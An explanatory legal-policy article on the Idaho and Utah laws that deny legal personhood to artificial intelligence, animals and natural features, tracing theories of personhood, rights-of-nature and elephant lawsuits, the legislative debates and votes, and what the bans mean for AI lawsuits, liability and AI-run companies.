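# The Idaho and Utah laws against legal personhood for artificial intelligence

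## What is a legal person, and who was asking for the term to be widened?

Idaho became the first US state to forbid legal personhood for artificial intelligence when its law took effect on 1 July 2022. Utah became the second on 1 May 2024. Both laws are short and list AI with animals, the natural environment and inanimate objects. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Matthew Liebman (2026) calls them nonpersonhood statutes, meaning laws that fix which things may not be legal persons. Liebman heads an animal-justice programme at the University of San Francisco and opposes both laws, and his article is the first full study of them.

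A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. In American law, this includes human beings, corporations, municipalities and even ships. A company with this status can sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, and is responsible for its own debts. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* traces judicial recognition of corporate rights to at least 1886. When Utah's legislators took up the subject, the state's code already defined "person" to include corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies.

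A legal person can have some of the rights of a human being without having all of them. Corporations have free speech rights, including the right to spend money on political advertising, but courts have refused them other rights that humans have. Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Inside Climate News that once a court or legislature recognises a nonhuman person, the next question is which rights it has and who speaks for it. A river, for example, could be a legal person with a right to flow and a guardian to sue on its behalf, but no right to vote.

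### Two theories of personhood

The standard definition of a legal person comes from two writers of the early twentieth century, John Chipman Gray and John Salmond, who both held that a person is whatever has legal rights or legal duties. Gray thought that a being with only rights or only duties was still a person. The definition does not depend on biology, intelligence or consciousness. The philosopher Richard Tur described personhood as an "empty slot" that anything capable of rights or duties can fill, and Gray discussed gods, animals and objects that earlier legal systems had treated as persons. On this view, a computer would become a legal person if a legislature gave it a single legal right.

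The legal scholar Visa Kurki calls this the orthodox view, and thinks it doesn't match what courts do. Liebman explains the problem using the two main theories of what a right is. Under the will theory, rights protect the choices of those able to choose. A newborn cannot make autonomous choices, so it has no rights. It has no duties either, so the orthodox view would make it a nonperson, yet the law treats every newborn as a person. Under the interest theory, rights protect their holders' interests. Anti-cruelty laws protect a dog's interest in not suffering, which gives the dog a right and should make it a person, but American courts have consistently refused to say that any animal is one.

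Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents", none of them necessary or sufficient. Some are passive: protection of life, liberty and body, standing in court, the ability to own property, not being property oneself, and counting as a victim under criminal law. Others are active, such as the ability to make contracts and start lawsuits. The active incidents also include liability for crimes and civil wrongs, which Kurki calls "onerous" legal personhood.

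A two-year-old has almost none of the active incidents of legal personhood. Nobody can prosecute her or hold her to a contract. But anyone who injures her commits a crime against her, and a guardian can sue on her behalf, so she has enough incidents to be a person. A dog has a few too, since anti-cruelty laws protect it and its owner can leave money in trust for its care. But it is still property, and on Kurki's account it has too few incidents to be a person.

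The law can also separate the rights and duties of personhood in uglier ways. American law generally treated enslaved people as property while punishing them for crimes. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman, who had none of the benefits of personhood, was still a "person" who could be punished under a statute against mail theft.

The bundle theory handles all these cases better than the orthodox theory, but it lacks that theory's simple test, because no set number of incidents makes a thing a person. Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes fit neither theory.

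### Rivers, lakes and ecosystems

The two laws responded to campaigns that were mostly about nature and animals. The rights of nature movement seeks to give rivers, lakes and ecosystems legal rights that someone can enforce on their behalf. Many Indigenous peoples had long treated the natural world as more like a relative than property. In American legal scholarship, the idea of legal rights for nature dates from 1972, when Christopher Stone published *Should Trees Have Standing?* Stone wrote that he was "quite seriously proposing" legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court endorsed the idea in a dissent.

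Supporters of legal personhood for nature hold that nature has value apart from its use to people. They also think that ordinary environmental law has failed, and that a river would be better protected if it could sue through a guardian than if it depended on regulators.

The sludge ordinance of Tamaqua Borough (2006), in Pennsylvania, barred corporations from spreading sewage sludge on land in the borough. It was also the first by an American municipality to make natural communities and ecosystems "persons" for the purpose of enforcing their civil rights. Any resident could sue over damage to these communities and ecosystems, and the compensation would go to the borough for restoration. A less often remembered clause narrowed the category by providing that corporations in the sludge business were *not* persons within the borough.

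Ecuador went much further in 2008 and put the rights of nature into its constitution. Its Constitutional Court has since required mining companies to do detailed scientific studies before they operate in ecologically sensitive areas. Inside Climate News reports that oil production has continued while judges work out how to balance the rights of nature against those of businesses and people. This is some evidence against the fear that such rights halt industry, though many environmentalists hoped for more.

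New Zealand's Whanganui River is the clearest case of a natural feature with full legal personhood. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the river all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, call it the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. An office of two people acts in the river's name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. But the Act leaves existing private property rights in the river and rights to its water unchanged unless it expressly provides otherwise.

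The best-known American attempt to give an ecosystem legal rights failed. In August 2014 pollution in Lake Erie made the tap water of Toledo, Ohio, undrinkable for nearly three days. In response, residents campaigned for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which voters added to the city charter in February 2019 with about 60 percent of the 16,215 votes cast. It gave the lake and its watershed a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", which any resident could enforce in court. A farming partnership that spread fertiliser in the watershed sued the day after the vote.

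Judge Jack Zouhary (2020), in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, struck down the whole measure on 27 February 2020. He found it too vague for people to know whether catching fish, pulling up weeds or using a small amount of fertiliser on a farm infringed the lake's right to flourish. He also found that Toledo had tried to override state law on a lake that borders four states and two countries. He thought the city could probably pass a valid law against water pollution if it drafted one carefully.

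Neither ground concerns whether a lake can hold rights. A clearly drafted state law would have avoided both problems, and campaigners in Utah wanted such a law for the Great Salt Lake. By Liebman's count, six countries, about seven tribal nations and about 50 US municipalities have adopted rights of nature in some form, but few of the American measures have been tested in court.

### Elephants in court

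Animal advocates have relied more on litigation. Some, following the lawyer Steven Wise, argue that animals with advanced minds are autonomous and so have a claim to liberty. Others, such as the legal scholar Gary Francione, think that the capacity for good and bad experiences is enough. The best-known lawsuits use habeas corpus, a procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Habeas corpus protects persons, so a court that used it to free an elephant would have to accept that the elephant was a person, at least for that purpose.

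The Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit that sues to win legal rights for animals, sought habeas corpus for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York. The state's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two on 14 June 2022, as the ABA Journal reported in *Happy the elephant isn’t a person entitled to freedom from detention*. Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, described habeas corpus as a safeguard for the liberty of human beings. Idaho's governor had signed the law against AI personhood in March, while Happy's case was still open.

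The Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result for five elephants on 21 January 2025. According to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the state's habeas statute covers persons and not animals, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". Wise's argument therefore fails under the Colorado statute even if the science behind it is correct.

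A third case is still open. In 2023 the group petitioned a Honolulu court on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the city's zoo, and the court dismissed the petition the next year. Brestovansky (2026), in *Are elephants people?*, reports that the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals sided with the zoo in its *Summary Disposition Order* (2026) of 28 January 2026, and that Judge Keith Hiraoka reasoned from the common law's distinction between "person" and "animal", for example in the law of theft. The state's Supreme Court agreed in June to take the case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, in *Hawaii Supreme Court Hearing*, invited supporters to the argument on 9 November 2026. Ladao (2026), in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, reported that the justices had heard the argument. As of mid-November, they had not ruled. A win for the elephants would end an unbroken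 run of defeats in American courts.

Judges in these cases have repeatedly suggested that advocates take the matter to legislatures. Liebman thinks the record in Idaho and Utah is a reason for judges to stop suggesting this.

### Artificial intelligence

The campaign to widen the term to include AI was by far the smallest. As of April 2026, no US court or legislature had recognised an AI system as a person. The only supposed precedent abroad is Sophia, a humanoid robot. Saudi Arabia announced at a technology investment conference in 2017 that it had granted Sophia citizenship, but the government never released any documents, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

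A serious moral argument for AI personhood is that if an AI system can be conscious and suffer, its suffering matters, and the law should be able to protect the system. Some proponents think a realistic chance of consciousness is enough to require moral consideration. Others doubt that a machine can have experiences at all. Even those who take the possibility seriously see a danger in acting on it, because a programmer might create billions of such beings with a few keystrokes, and giving them all votes and property could overwhelm human politics. To avoid this dilemma, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI.

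The liability argument for personhood applies whether or not AI is conscious. AI systems can act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot explain, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for any harm they cause. If the system itself were a legal person, a victim could sue it. But an AI with no assets cannot pay damages, so it would probably also need the right to own property. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest has pointed to the risk that personhood for AI could protect the humans behind a system from liability, much as incorporation now protects shareholders.

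In early 2024, while Utah's bill awaited the governor's signature, Debele wrote *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of nature. Debele noted that the ban on personhood for nature responded to an existing movement, while the ban for AI was "purely speculative".

### The earlier laws in Ohio and Florida

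Two states had already passed laws against the rights of nature, and neither law mentioned AI. *Rights of Nature and the Lake Erie Bill of Rights* describes how opponents of the Toledo measure added a provision to an Ohio budget bill while the farm's lawsuit was still under way. The Ohio Revised Code lists the provision's effective date as 17 October 2019, four months before Zouhary's ruling. Under the provision, titled *Standing of nature or ecosystem*, nature and ecosystems cannot bring or join a case in a court of common pleas, the state's main trial court, and nobody may bring one there for them. State agencies can still enforce pollution and wildlife laws. The provision does not address personhood or what cities may enact, so a city could still write a lake's rights into its charter, but the courts of common pleas would not hear a case brought in the lake's name.

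Florida's 2020 law is a preemption law in the strict sense, a state law that takes a decision away from cities and counties. The Florida Statutes' *Environmental Protection Act* (2025) bars cities and counties from giving legal rights to animals, plants, rivers, lakes or anything else in nature. In 2020, 89 percent of voters in Orange County nevertheless approved a charter amendment giving local waters a right to exist and flow. A local campaigner then sued a company and the head of the state's environmental agency on behalf of several lakes, streams and marshes, which were named as plaintiffs.

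Judge Wozniak (2024) ruled against the waters in *Wilde Cypress Branch v. Hamilton* because state law forbade the county to grant them rights. The charter provision was therefore void, and the waters had no other legal basis for a claim. The judge did not address whether a lake is the kind of thing that can have rights.

Florida's and Ohio's laws work differently from Idaho's and Utah's, though environmental groups and reporters tend to count the four together, which makes sense politically. Florida's preemption law bars local governments from giving a river rights, but the state legislature can still do so without changing that ban. A nonpersonhood statute denies legal personhood outright, and Utah's binds courts and the state legislature as well as local governments. If a judge in Salt Lake City received a habeas petition for an elephant, the statute would forbid her to recognise the animal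 as a legal person. The Florida law would put no such limit on a judge in Orlando.

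## Why did Idaho and Utah pass these laws?

Idaho passed its law as a precaution against campaigns elsewhere, and the sponsor admitted there were none in Idaho. Utah passed its law in response to a campaign under way in the state to win legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators in both states talked mostly about natural resources, farm animals and the special status of human beings, and mentioned AI only in passing.

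### Idaho's first bill and its replacement

Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative from Middleton, brought House Bill 647 to the House State Affairs Committee in February 2022. She said some organisations were seeking personhood for nonhuman entities to limit access to natural resources, according to Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*. She repeated this at a hearing on 23 February, and the committee recommended that the full House pass the bill.

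The bill had a drafting problem. It denied personhood to "animals", and humans are animals, so read literally, it meant nobody in Idaho could be granted personhood. It also covered "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations. According to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 647* (2022), the bill reached the House floor on 25 February, but the House returned it to committee without a vote.

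Nichols returned on 1 March with House Bill 720. The new bill used the term "nonhuman animals" and added a saving clause, which protected corporations, municipalities and other existing legal entities from the bill's effect. The House suspended its rules and passed the bill two days later.

Nichols had two reasons besides access to natural resources. She told a Senate committee on 18 March that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. She spoke of a "great push" to give farm animals personhood. She also thought that personhood for nonhumans devalued human rights by putting animals and AI on the same level as people.

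When asked whether any of this was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols said no such efforts existed there and called her bill "proactive". She was not quite right, because Inside Climate News lists the Nez Perce Tribe, in Idaho, among the tribal nations with rights of nature laws. Liebman, who went through the recordings of the hearings, does not report anyone mentioning the tribe.

### The tree, the orangutan and the brothel

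Nichols had no cases from Idaho, so she offered three from other places. Liebman checked them and found that Nichols had the facts wrong in all three.

The first was a tree that Nichols said had received personhood after its owner died and now owned the house and everything around it. This is an oak in Athens, Georgia, known as the Tree That Owns Itself. According to local lore, a Colonel W. H. Jackson deeded the tree to itself in 1832 out of love for it, along with the land within eight feet of it. The local newspaper first mentioned the deed in 1890, when few people in the city knew of it, and some people doubt it ever existed. No judge has ruled on the tree's legal status, but the town treats the claim as good.

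Nichols's second example, Sandra the orangutan, was more accurate. Sandra was born in a German zoo in 1986 and went to the Buenos Aires Zoo in 1994. An Argentine animal rights group petitioned for habeas corpus on her behalf in 2014. One appeal court said that animals hold rights, and an administrative court then declared Sandra a nonhuman person. Another appeal court struck out that part of the ruling, but the zoo still gave her up, and she went to a sanctuary in Florida. Nichols told the committee that under an agreement Sandra's personhood would follow her into the United States. Liebman found no such agreement, and Sandra was no longer legally a person when she moved.

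The third example was the only one that involved machines. In 2018 a Canadian company called KinkySdollS announced plans for a brothel in Houston, Texas, where customers would pay to use sex robots. Nichols said that "they were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". Liebman found no sign that anyone in Houston had raised the robots' rights. The company had no motive to seek such rights, since it would then have owed the robots wages and safe working conditions. The city council banned the business, the surrounding county followed, and the company dropped the project.

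The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank that scores bills, made a better-prepared case for the bill in an analysis published the day after Nichols introduced her replacement bill. In *House Bill 720*, Miller (2022) cited the Nonhuman Rights Project's lawsuits for chimpanzees and elephants, and an essay by two Rutgers law professors who wrote that a just world would have no pets, zoos or barns of cows. Miller also cited a federal magistrate judge in Cincinnati who in 2021 recognised the descendants of the drug lord Pablo Escobar's hippos as "interested persons". That order only helped lawyers gather evidence for a case in Colombia, but it was closer to an American precedent than anything Nichols mentioned.

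### Questions in the Idaho Senate

Michelle Stennett, the Democratic leader in the Idaho Senate, questioned Nichols about the bill because she thought it "not consistent" for the law to accept corporations as persons but refuse every other nonhuman. Nichols replied, correctly, that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood, but this did not explain why the law should treat corporations differently.

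Grant Burgoyne, another Democrat on the committee, sided with Nichols. He called personhood for animals "absurd and ridiculous and wrong" and said the whole idea, including personhood for AI, struck him as "a little too 'woke'".

The Senate floor debate was not much deeper. Lee Heider, who presented the bill there, warned that without it a person who kicked a cat across the street could be arrested for kicking a human. Idaho's anti-cruelty law already protected cats without treating them as people. James Patrick said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The Senate passed the bill on 23 March, and Governor Brad Little signed it eight days later.

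### The Great Salt Lake

The Great Salt Lake in Utah is shrinking, partly because of climate change and drought and partly because people divert the water that would refill it. As it dries, its exposed bed releases dust, arsenic and other toxins into the air. The campaign that Inside Climate News describes had proposed a state law that would recognise the lake's right to exist and to hold enough water for a healthy ecosystem, and would have an adviser or advisory body speak for the lake and its watershed.

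Walt Brooks, a Republican representative from St. George, introduced House Bill 249 in January 2024. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) gives its purpose as stopping governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in "certain categories of nonhumans", and does not name the lake. Brooks said the idea came from a constituent and that he had laughed at it, because it seemed silly to have to say what a person is. After looking the subject up online, he concluded that lawyers and environmentalists were using personhood as a "weapon". He thought existing environmental laws were a better tool and said he favoured strengthening them.

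Brooks gave examples too, and they were more accurate than Nichols's. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that he cited the failed attempt to free an elephant from a New York zoo and a Brazilian town that had used personhood to keep a river flowing to Indigenous communities. He also told the House committee that some people regard making a cow pregnant without its consent as sexual harassment. This would be a caricature of the main animal rights groups, but Brooks did not invent the idea. Liebman cites two scholarly articles that discuss the breeding of dairy cows in terms of reproductive oppression and sexualised violence.

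Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, on 23 January. Nan Seymour, of the coalition Save Our Great Salt Lake, called the lake sacred and said that the bill blocked "a globally proven path to restoration". The phrase "globally proven" overstated the evidence, since Ecuador's record with rights of nature is mixed. Sadie Braddock, a master's student, told the committee about a statewide survey begun by Utah State University, in which 60 percent of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake.

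The survey shows that the campaign had substantial public support in a conservative state. It doesn't show that 60 percent of Utahns opposed the bill, because someone might want the lake to have rights without wanting it to be a legal person. Senator Michael Kennedy, who supported the bill, came close to this position. He asked its opponents how they would give a cow a driver's licence or the vote, but he also said the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "proliferate" and "be functional" without making it a person. Brooks had told the House much the same about lakes and streams.

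Kennedy's distinction is impossible under the orthodox view of personhood but makes sense under Kurki's bundle theory. A legislature that followed Kennedy's suggestion could give the campaigners much of what they asked for.

Norm Thurston, a Republican on the House committee, had a more practical objection. He said that the state already had ways to protect animals, and that giving them the rights of a person "creates a whole morass of problems", starting with who would be the guardian. This was a reasonable worry, since two people who both claim to speak for a lake may disagree. But a law can specify who represents it. New Zealand's law did this for the Whanganui River, and the Utah campaigners had proposed an official spokesman for the lake. Thurston's objection is an argument against vague laws more than against all laws of this kind.

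A Utah House committee voted 13 to 1 for the bill, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2024). At the Senate committee's hearing on 5 February, speakers debated what the word "person" means. Brooks said that the bill "clarifies what a human being is". Sarah Woodbury, a graduate student in environmental sociology, replied that being a legal person and being human are different things. John Meier, another resident, added that personhood lets an entity's interests be represented in court, as corporations' interests already are. Kennedy answered, incorrectly under Utah's own code, that corporations had some rights but not personhood. The committee approved the bill by two votes to one, with three members absent, according to the Utah State Senate (2024). The full Senate passed it ten days later without debate.

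Critics outside the legislature also objected that the sponsors had not consulted Utah's tribes, many of which believe that people and nature have responsibilities to each other. George Hardeen, a spokesman for the Navajo Nation, would not comment on the bill but told Inside Climate News that state lawmakers "approach these things from a political perspective, not a spiritual perspective". Navajo Nation law has recognised rights of nature since 2002, and Utah law does not apply on the Nation's land unless Congress authorises it.

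Animal groups campaigned against the bill too. Rise for Animals' *Utah Residents Must Act to Defend Animals and Democracy* argued that it would further entrench the animal industry, a year after Utah stopped local governments from regulating businesses that use animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked Governor Spencer Cox to veto the bill, arguing that it confused "human" with "legal person" and took power from courts and legislatures. Cox signed it on 20 March.

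### The votes

Both laws passed easily, and the votes followed party lines closely. The names in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) and in FastDemocracy's *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), together with KSL's report of a party-line vote in the Utah Senate, give these totals:

| Chamber and date | Result | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats for | Democrats against |
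|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho House, 3 March 2022 | 50–17 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Idaho Senate, 23 March 2022 | 30–5 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Utah House, 30 January 2024 | 58–11 | 57 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Utah Senate, 15 February 2024 | 19–6 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 157–39 | 154 | 5 | 3 | 34 |

Liebman gives the Republican vote as 162 to 5, which cannot be right because only 157 legislators voted yes in total. Liebman's other party figures match the table, and the correction does not affect the argument that the parties split.

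### Was it a moral panic?

Liebman attributes the laws to the politics of the legislators who passed them. The sponsors, Nichols and Brooks, were both conservative Republicans. Liebman places both on the far right, but with much more evidence for Nichols than for Brooks, who was "far less of a firebrand". Brooks had said that the Bible was the book that best explained his political philosophy, and had compared the need to define a person with the need to define a woman. Liebman also cites surveys that link conservatism with opposition to animal rights, and argues that the right has a long history of resisting full personhood for Black people, immigrants and women.

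The votes fit the claim that this was a partisan issue. They fit less well with the idea that conservatives resist any widening of personhood. Liebman's footnotes contain the best counterexample, the anti-abortion movement's campaign to make fetuses legal persons. Legislators have proposed 36 bills to do this since the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and at least six have passed. A simpler explanation for both the laws and this campaign is that many conservatives think every human being, but no animal or river, should be a legal person.

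Liebman goes further and accuses the sponsors of creating a "moral panic". The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term for episodes in which a society comes to see a group or condition as a threat to its values, often because people grossly exaggerate the danger. As evidence, Liebman cites Nichols's three examples, the Idaho bill's declaration of an emergency, and both sponsors' claim that advocates want animals and nature to have the same rights as people. Advocates disagree about which rights animals should have, but none argues that animals should have exactly the same rights as humans. Grant Wilson of the Earth Law Center told Inside Climate News that the baseline rights for nature were to exist, to be healthy and to have representation.

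Liebman is right that Idaho's legislators heard false information and that sponsors in both states misdescribed their opponents. "Panic" is a less convincing description. The declared emergency made little practical difference, because the law still took effect three months after the governor signed it. Idaho's senators joked about tractors, and Utah's didn't debate the bill on the floor at all. Nichols's account of coming to the subject through an industry worried about its business describes ordinary lobbying.

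The supporters also had arguments that did not depend on the bad examples. Miller argued from property rights, which on this view include "the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". Legal personhood could conflict with these rights. Some animal advocates want to end the ownership of animals, and if they succeeded, livestock farming could not continue in its current form. If the Great Salt Lake had a right to enough water, people who now divert that water would have to take less. Whether these losses would be worth it is a political question, and ranchers and irrigators had good reason to care about it.

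A second argument was that human beings are unique and the law should recognize this. Karen Andrews, a constituent of Brooks, told the Senate committee that stretching "person" to cover lakes and rodents would "change what humanity is". Wesley J. Smith, of the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, wrote in Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”* that rights for nature would shrink human rights as inflation shrinks the value of money. The comparison works where rights compete for the same thing, such as water, but it is hard to see how it works elsewhere. If an elephant had a right to leave a zoo, the zoo would lose something, but this would not weaken anyone's freedom of speech or right to a fair trial.

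Smith's answer to Stennett's question about corporations was that a corporation, unlike a river, is an association of human beings, and that the law gives it rights to make business easier. This is a coherent reason to treat the two differently, although a legislature might still have another good reason to give a river rights.

Supporters in Utah also promised legal clarity, but this was their weakest argument. Brooks said that the aim was "to define personhood as a human being", which would exclude corporations. When Inside Climate News asked him whether corporations should lose their legal personhood, he would not say.

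### How little of the debate was about AI

In Idaho, Nichols named AI in her lists of things that might become persons and told the story about the brothel. Burgoyne mentioned AI once, also in a list. In Utah, none of Brooks's examples involved AI, and Liebman's detailed account of the hearings and floor debates quotes no remarks about it. There is no sign that anyone in either state discussed whether an AI system could be conscious or who should pay when one causes harm, which are the two main reasons for considering AI personhood.

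No sponsor explained why AI was in the bill. Smith wrote that environmentalists had been seeking rights for every category on Utah's list, which begins with AI, but named no environmentalist who had sought rights for AI. Property rights are a more plausible reason, since Miller counted technology among the things people should be free to own and control. Or Utah may simply have built on Idaho's list, since Utah's list includes everything on it.

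The politics of AI personhood are also less settled than those of animals and rivers. Liebman notes that some progressive scholars reject robot rights as a smokescreen for the companies that profit from AI, so a bill about AI alone might well have divided the parties differently. Idaho's governor signed the law eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few state legislators had much reason to think about AI personhood. Utah's legislators considered their bill more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but they still talked about cows and the lake.

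## What do the laws forbid, and how firmly?

Both laws stop an AI system from becoming a legal person, which almost certainly means that it cannot sue, own property or owe damages in its own name. Neither clearly stops the state from punishing people who mistreat AI systems, just as both states punish people who mistreat animals. No court has applied either law to AI, so these conclusions are inferences from the laws' wording and from how the law treats animals.

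### The two texts

Idaho's law is two sentences long, and about half of Utah's is definitions. The table compares the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) with the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024).

| | Idaho | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Nobody in particular | Courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies, and other state or local bodies that make rules or decide cases |
| Forbidden act | Granting personhood | Granting or recognising legal personhood |
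| Things excluded | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | AI, inanimate objects, water, land, buildings, atmospheric gases, weather, astronomical objects, plants, animals and all other nonhuman organisms |
| Meaning of "personhood" | No definition | The legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, under state law |
| Meaning of "artificial intelligence" | No definition | No definition |
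| Corporations | A saving clause protects entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022 | Not on the list |

Utah's ban applies to "governmental entities", so a private company there can call its chatbot a person, but no Utah court may treat the chatbot as one. Idaho's ban probably covers much the same bodies, since only courts and lawmakers can grant personhood.

Utah's extra word, "recognise", closes a possible loophole. Lawyers for the elephants argued that the common law already protected their clients, so judges only had to recognise an existing right. An Idaho judge could likewise say that she was recognising personhood, not granting it. That argument would be weak, because the elephant would end up a legal person either way, but Utah's wording rules it out.

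The missing definition of AI probably does not matter much, because software outside the term would have no better claim to personhood than software inside it. A robot is also arguably an inanimate object, and the laws deny personhood to those too.

Corporations keep their legal personhood under both laws, though the drafting is clumsy. Read literally, Idaho's saving clause covers only entities that existed before July 2022, so it would not protect a company founded in 2023. The more sensible reading is that it covers the *kinds* of entity that Idaho recognised at that date. In Utah, the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) claimed that the law had put corporate personhood in doubt, partly because the sponsor would not say what he intended. This claim is unconvincing because corporations are not on Utah's list, and the state's general definitions count them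 as persons. FindLaw's copy of the code shows that those definitions apply throughout unless a chapter expressly provides a different one. The new chapter defines "legal personhood" but not "person", so the general definition of "person" still applies.

Utah's phrase "other than an individual" mainly stops a court from giving an AI system the rights and obligations of either a human or a corporation. The law professor Sital Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, instead reads the phrase as preserving corporate personhood.

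### Protection without personhood

Both personhood bans list animals, but neither repealed its state's anti-cruelty laws. According to Liebman, Utah entitles some animals to necessary food, water, care and shelter, and forbids people to torture them or kill them without legal authority; Idaho requires wholesome food and clean water, and forbids malicious killing. Both states' anti-cruelty laws have large exceptions, for farming and research among other things, and an animal-law group ranked Utah 44th and Idaho 48th among the states for animal protection in 2024.

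A legislature that wanted to protect AI systems could copy animal cruelty laws by putting duties on people and giving the system no power to act in court. A duty not to torment an AI system shouldn't make the system a legal person, just as a duty to feed a dog doesn't make the dog one. The comparison is imperfect because the legislators knew about anti-cruelty laws and didn't want to abolish them, whereas nobody asked them about mistreating software.

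Utah's pet trusts go further than anti-cruelty laws, because people can leave money in trust for a pet and the trustee may not spend it on anything else. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that a pet with a right to trust money is a legal person, at least for that purpose, and that the ban had therefore made such trusts unenforceable. The Utah Attorney General's Office replied in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) that the law "does not strip away existing rights". But the office did not treat pet trusts as wholly safe, since it wrote in the same motion that if a disgruntled relative contested one, the dispute would probably involve the ban.

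It is unclear how much Utah's law forbids, because it defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a person. If this means all of those rights and obligations together, giving AI a single protection does not grant it personhood. If it means any right that a person has, even a narrow protection might be unlawful.

The survival of the anti-cruelty laws favours the first reading, as do the statements by Brooks and Kennedy that Utah could give a lake rights without making it a person. The words "rights *and* obligations" also suggest a package. But the Utah Attorney General's Office wrote of granting an animal personhood "for purposes of the right to contract", which suggests that a single right could be enough. The first reading is more likely, but a Utah court could choose the second.

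Idaho's law does not define personhood, but its saving clause refers to "the status of legal person", which suggests that the ban concerns an overall status rather than each separate right.

### Three measures for AI

Idaho's ban would probably allow a legislature or city council to make it a crime to deliberately torment an AI system. Nichols told Kalantry by email that the ban was meant to avoid giving machines "the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts", and such a criminal law would not give them that standing. A sponsor's explanation years later is weak evidence of what a legislature meant, but this one fits the text.

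In Utah, the answer depends partly on who passes the measure. The state legislature could remove any doubt by writing an exception into its own ban, but a city council could not. Someone charged under a Salt Lake City ordinance could argue that the council had granted AI a legal right, and the city would have to persuade a court to adopt the package reading.

A lawsuit in an AI system's own name would almost certainly fail in both states. Utah's law binds courts directly, and Idaho put its ban in the chapter of its code on who can be a party to a civil case. The suit would probably fail in other states too. The Utah Attorney General's Office cited a 2009 case in which a federal appeals court held that Lady Brown Dog, a dog named as a co-plaintiff, could not sue under disability law. Under the bans, Idaho and Utah judges may not take a different view. The system's owner could still sue someone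 who damaged it, as with any other property.

A victim could not sue the AI system either, because liability is one of the burdens of personhood. She would have to sue the company that made it or the person who used it. Kalantry, who opposes AI personhood for different reasons than the sponsors do, thinks this is better for victims because a developer will have more money than it would set aside for its AI.

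The third measure is a company run entirely by software. The forum post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences* suggests that Utah's ban may stop an AI system from forming a corporation. That seems right, but a human could form one and let the software make every decision. The company would be a legal person in either state, able to own property, sign contracts and sue. The software could not own the shares or hold an office that the law reserves for persons. Neither ban addresses whether company law allows a business with no human in charge.

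Linda Halsey (2024), in *Why Idaho Should Revisit Its Prohibition of Personhood for AI*, argues that this situation exposes a contradiction, writing in a passage Liebman quotes that Idaho's ban "conflicts with corporate personhood in the context of autonomous corporations". Refusing personhood to an AI system while granting it to a company the system controls does create a tension, because the software gets many of the practical powers of a person through the company. But the two rules would contradict each other only if the company and the software were the same thing, and the law treats them as different, since a corporation is a legal person whoever runs it.

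Halsey's argument would be stronger against a new kind of entity, created after 1 July 2022 for businesses with no human owners or managers. Idaho's saving clause would not cover it, and a court might decide that the entity was really an AI. A legislature that wanted to create such entities would be wise to amend the ban first.

### Do the laws fit any theory of personhood?

Liebman argues that the laws fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood. In Liebman's view, anti-cruelty laws give animals rights. Under the orthodox theory, animals in Idaho and Utah are therefore already persons, even though the statutes deny them personhood.

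Liebman considers three possible meanings of the bans under the bundle theory. If they forbid nonhumans from having *any* of the incidents, they conflict with the anti-cruelty laws. If they forbid nonhumans only from having *all* of them, they forbid very little, since many humans, such as small children, lack some. If they forbid nonhumans from having *enough* incidents to count as persons, nobody knows how many that is. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property.

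The first half of this argument repeats Kurki's objection to the orthodox theory, so it counts against that theory as much as against the statutes. The second half is too harsh. "Enough incidents" is vague, but it describes how both states already treat dogs. The vagueness would be a problem for a city council that wanted to protect AI systems, but it would not help an AI system gain the rights to sue, own property and sign contracts, because those rights together would be well over any plausible threshold for personhood.

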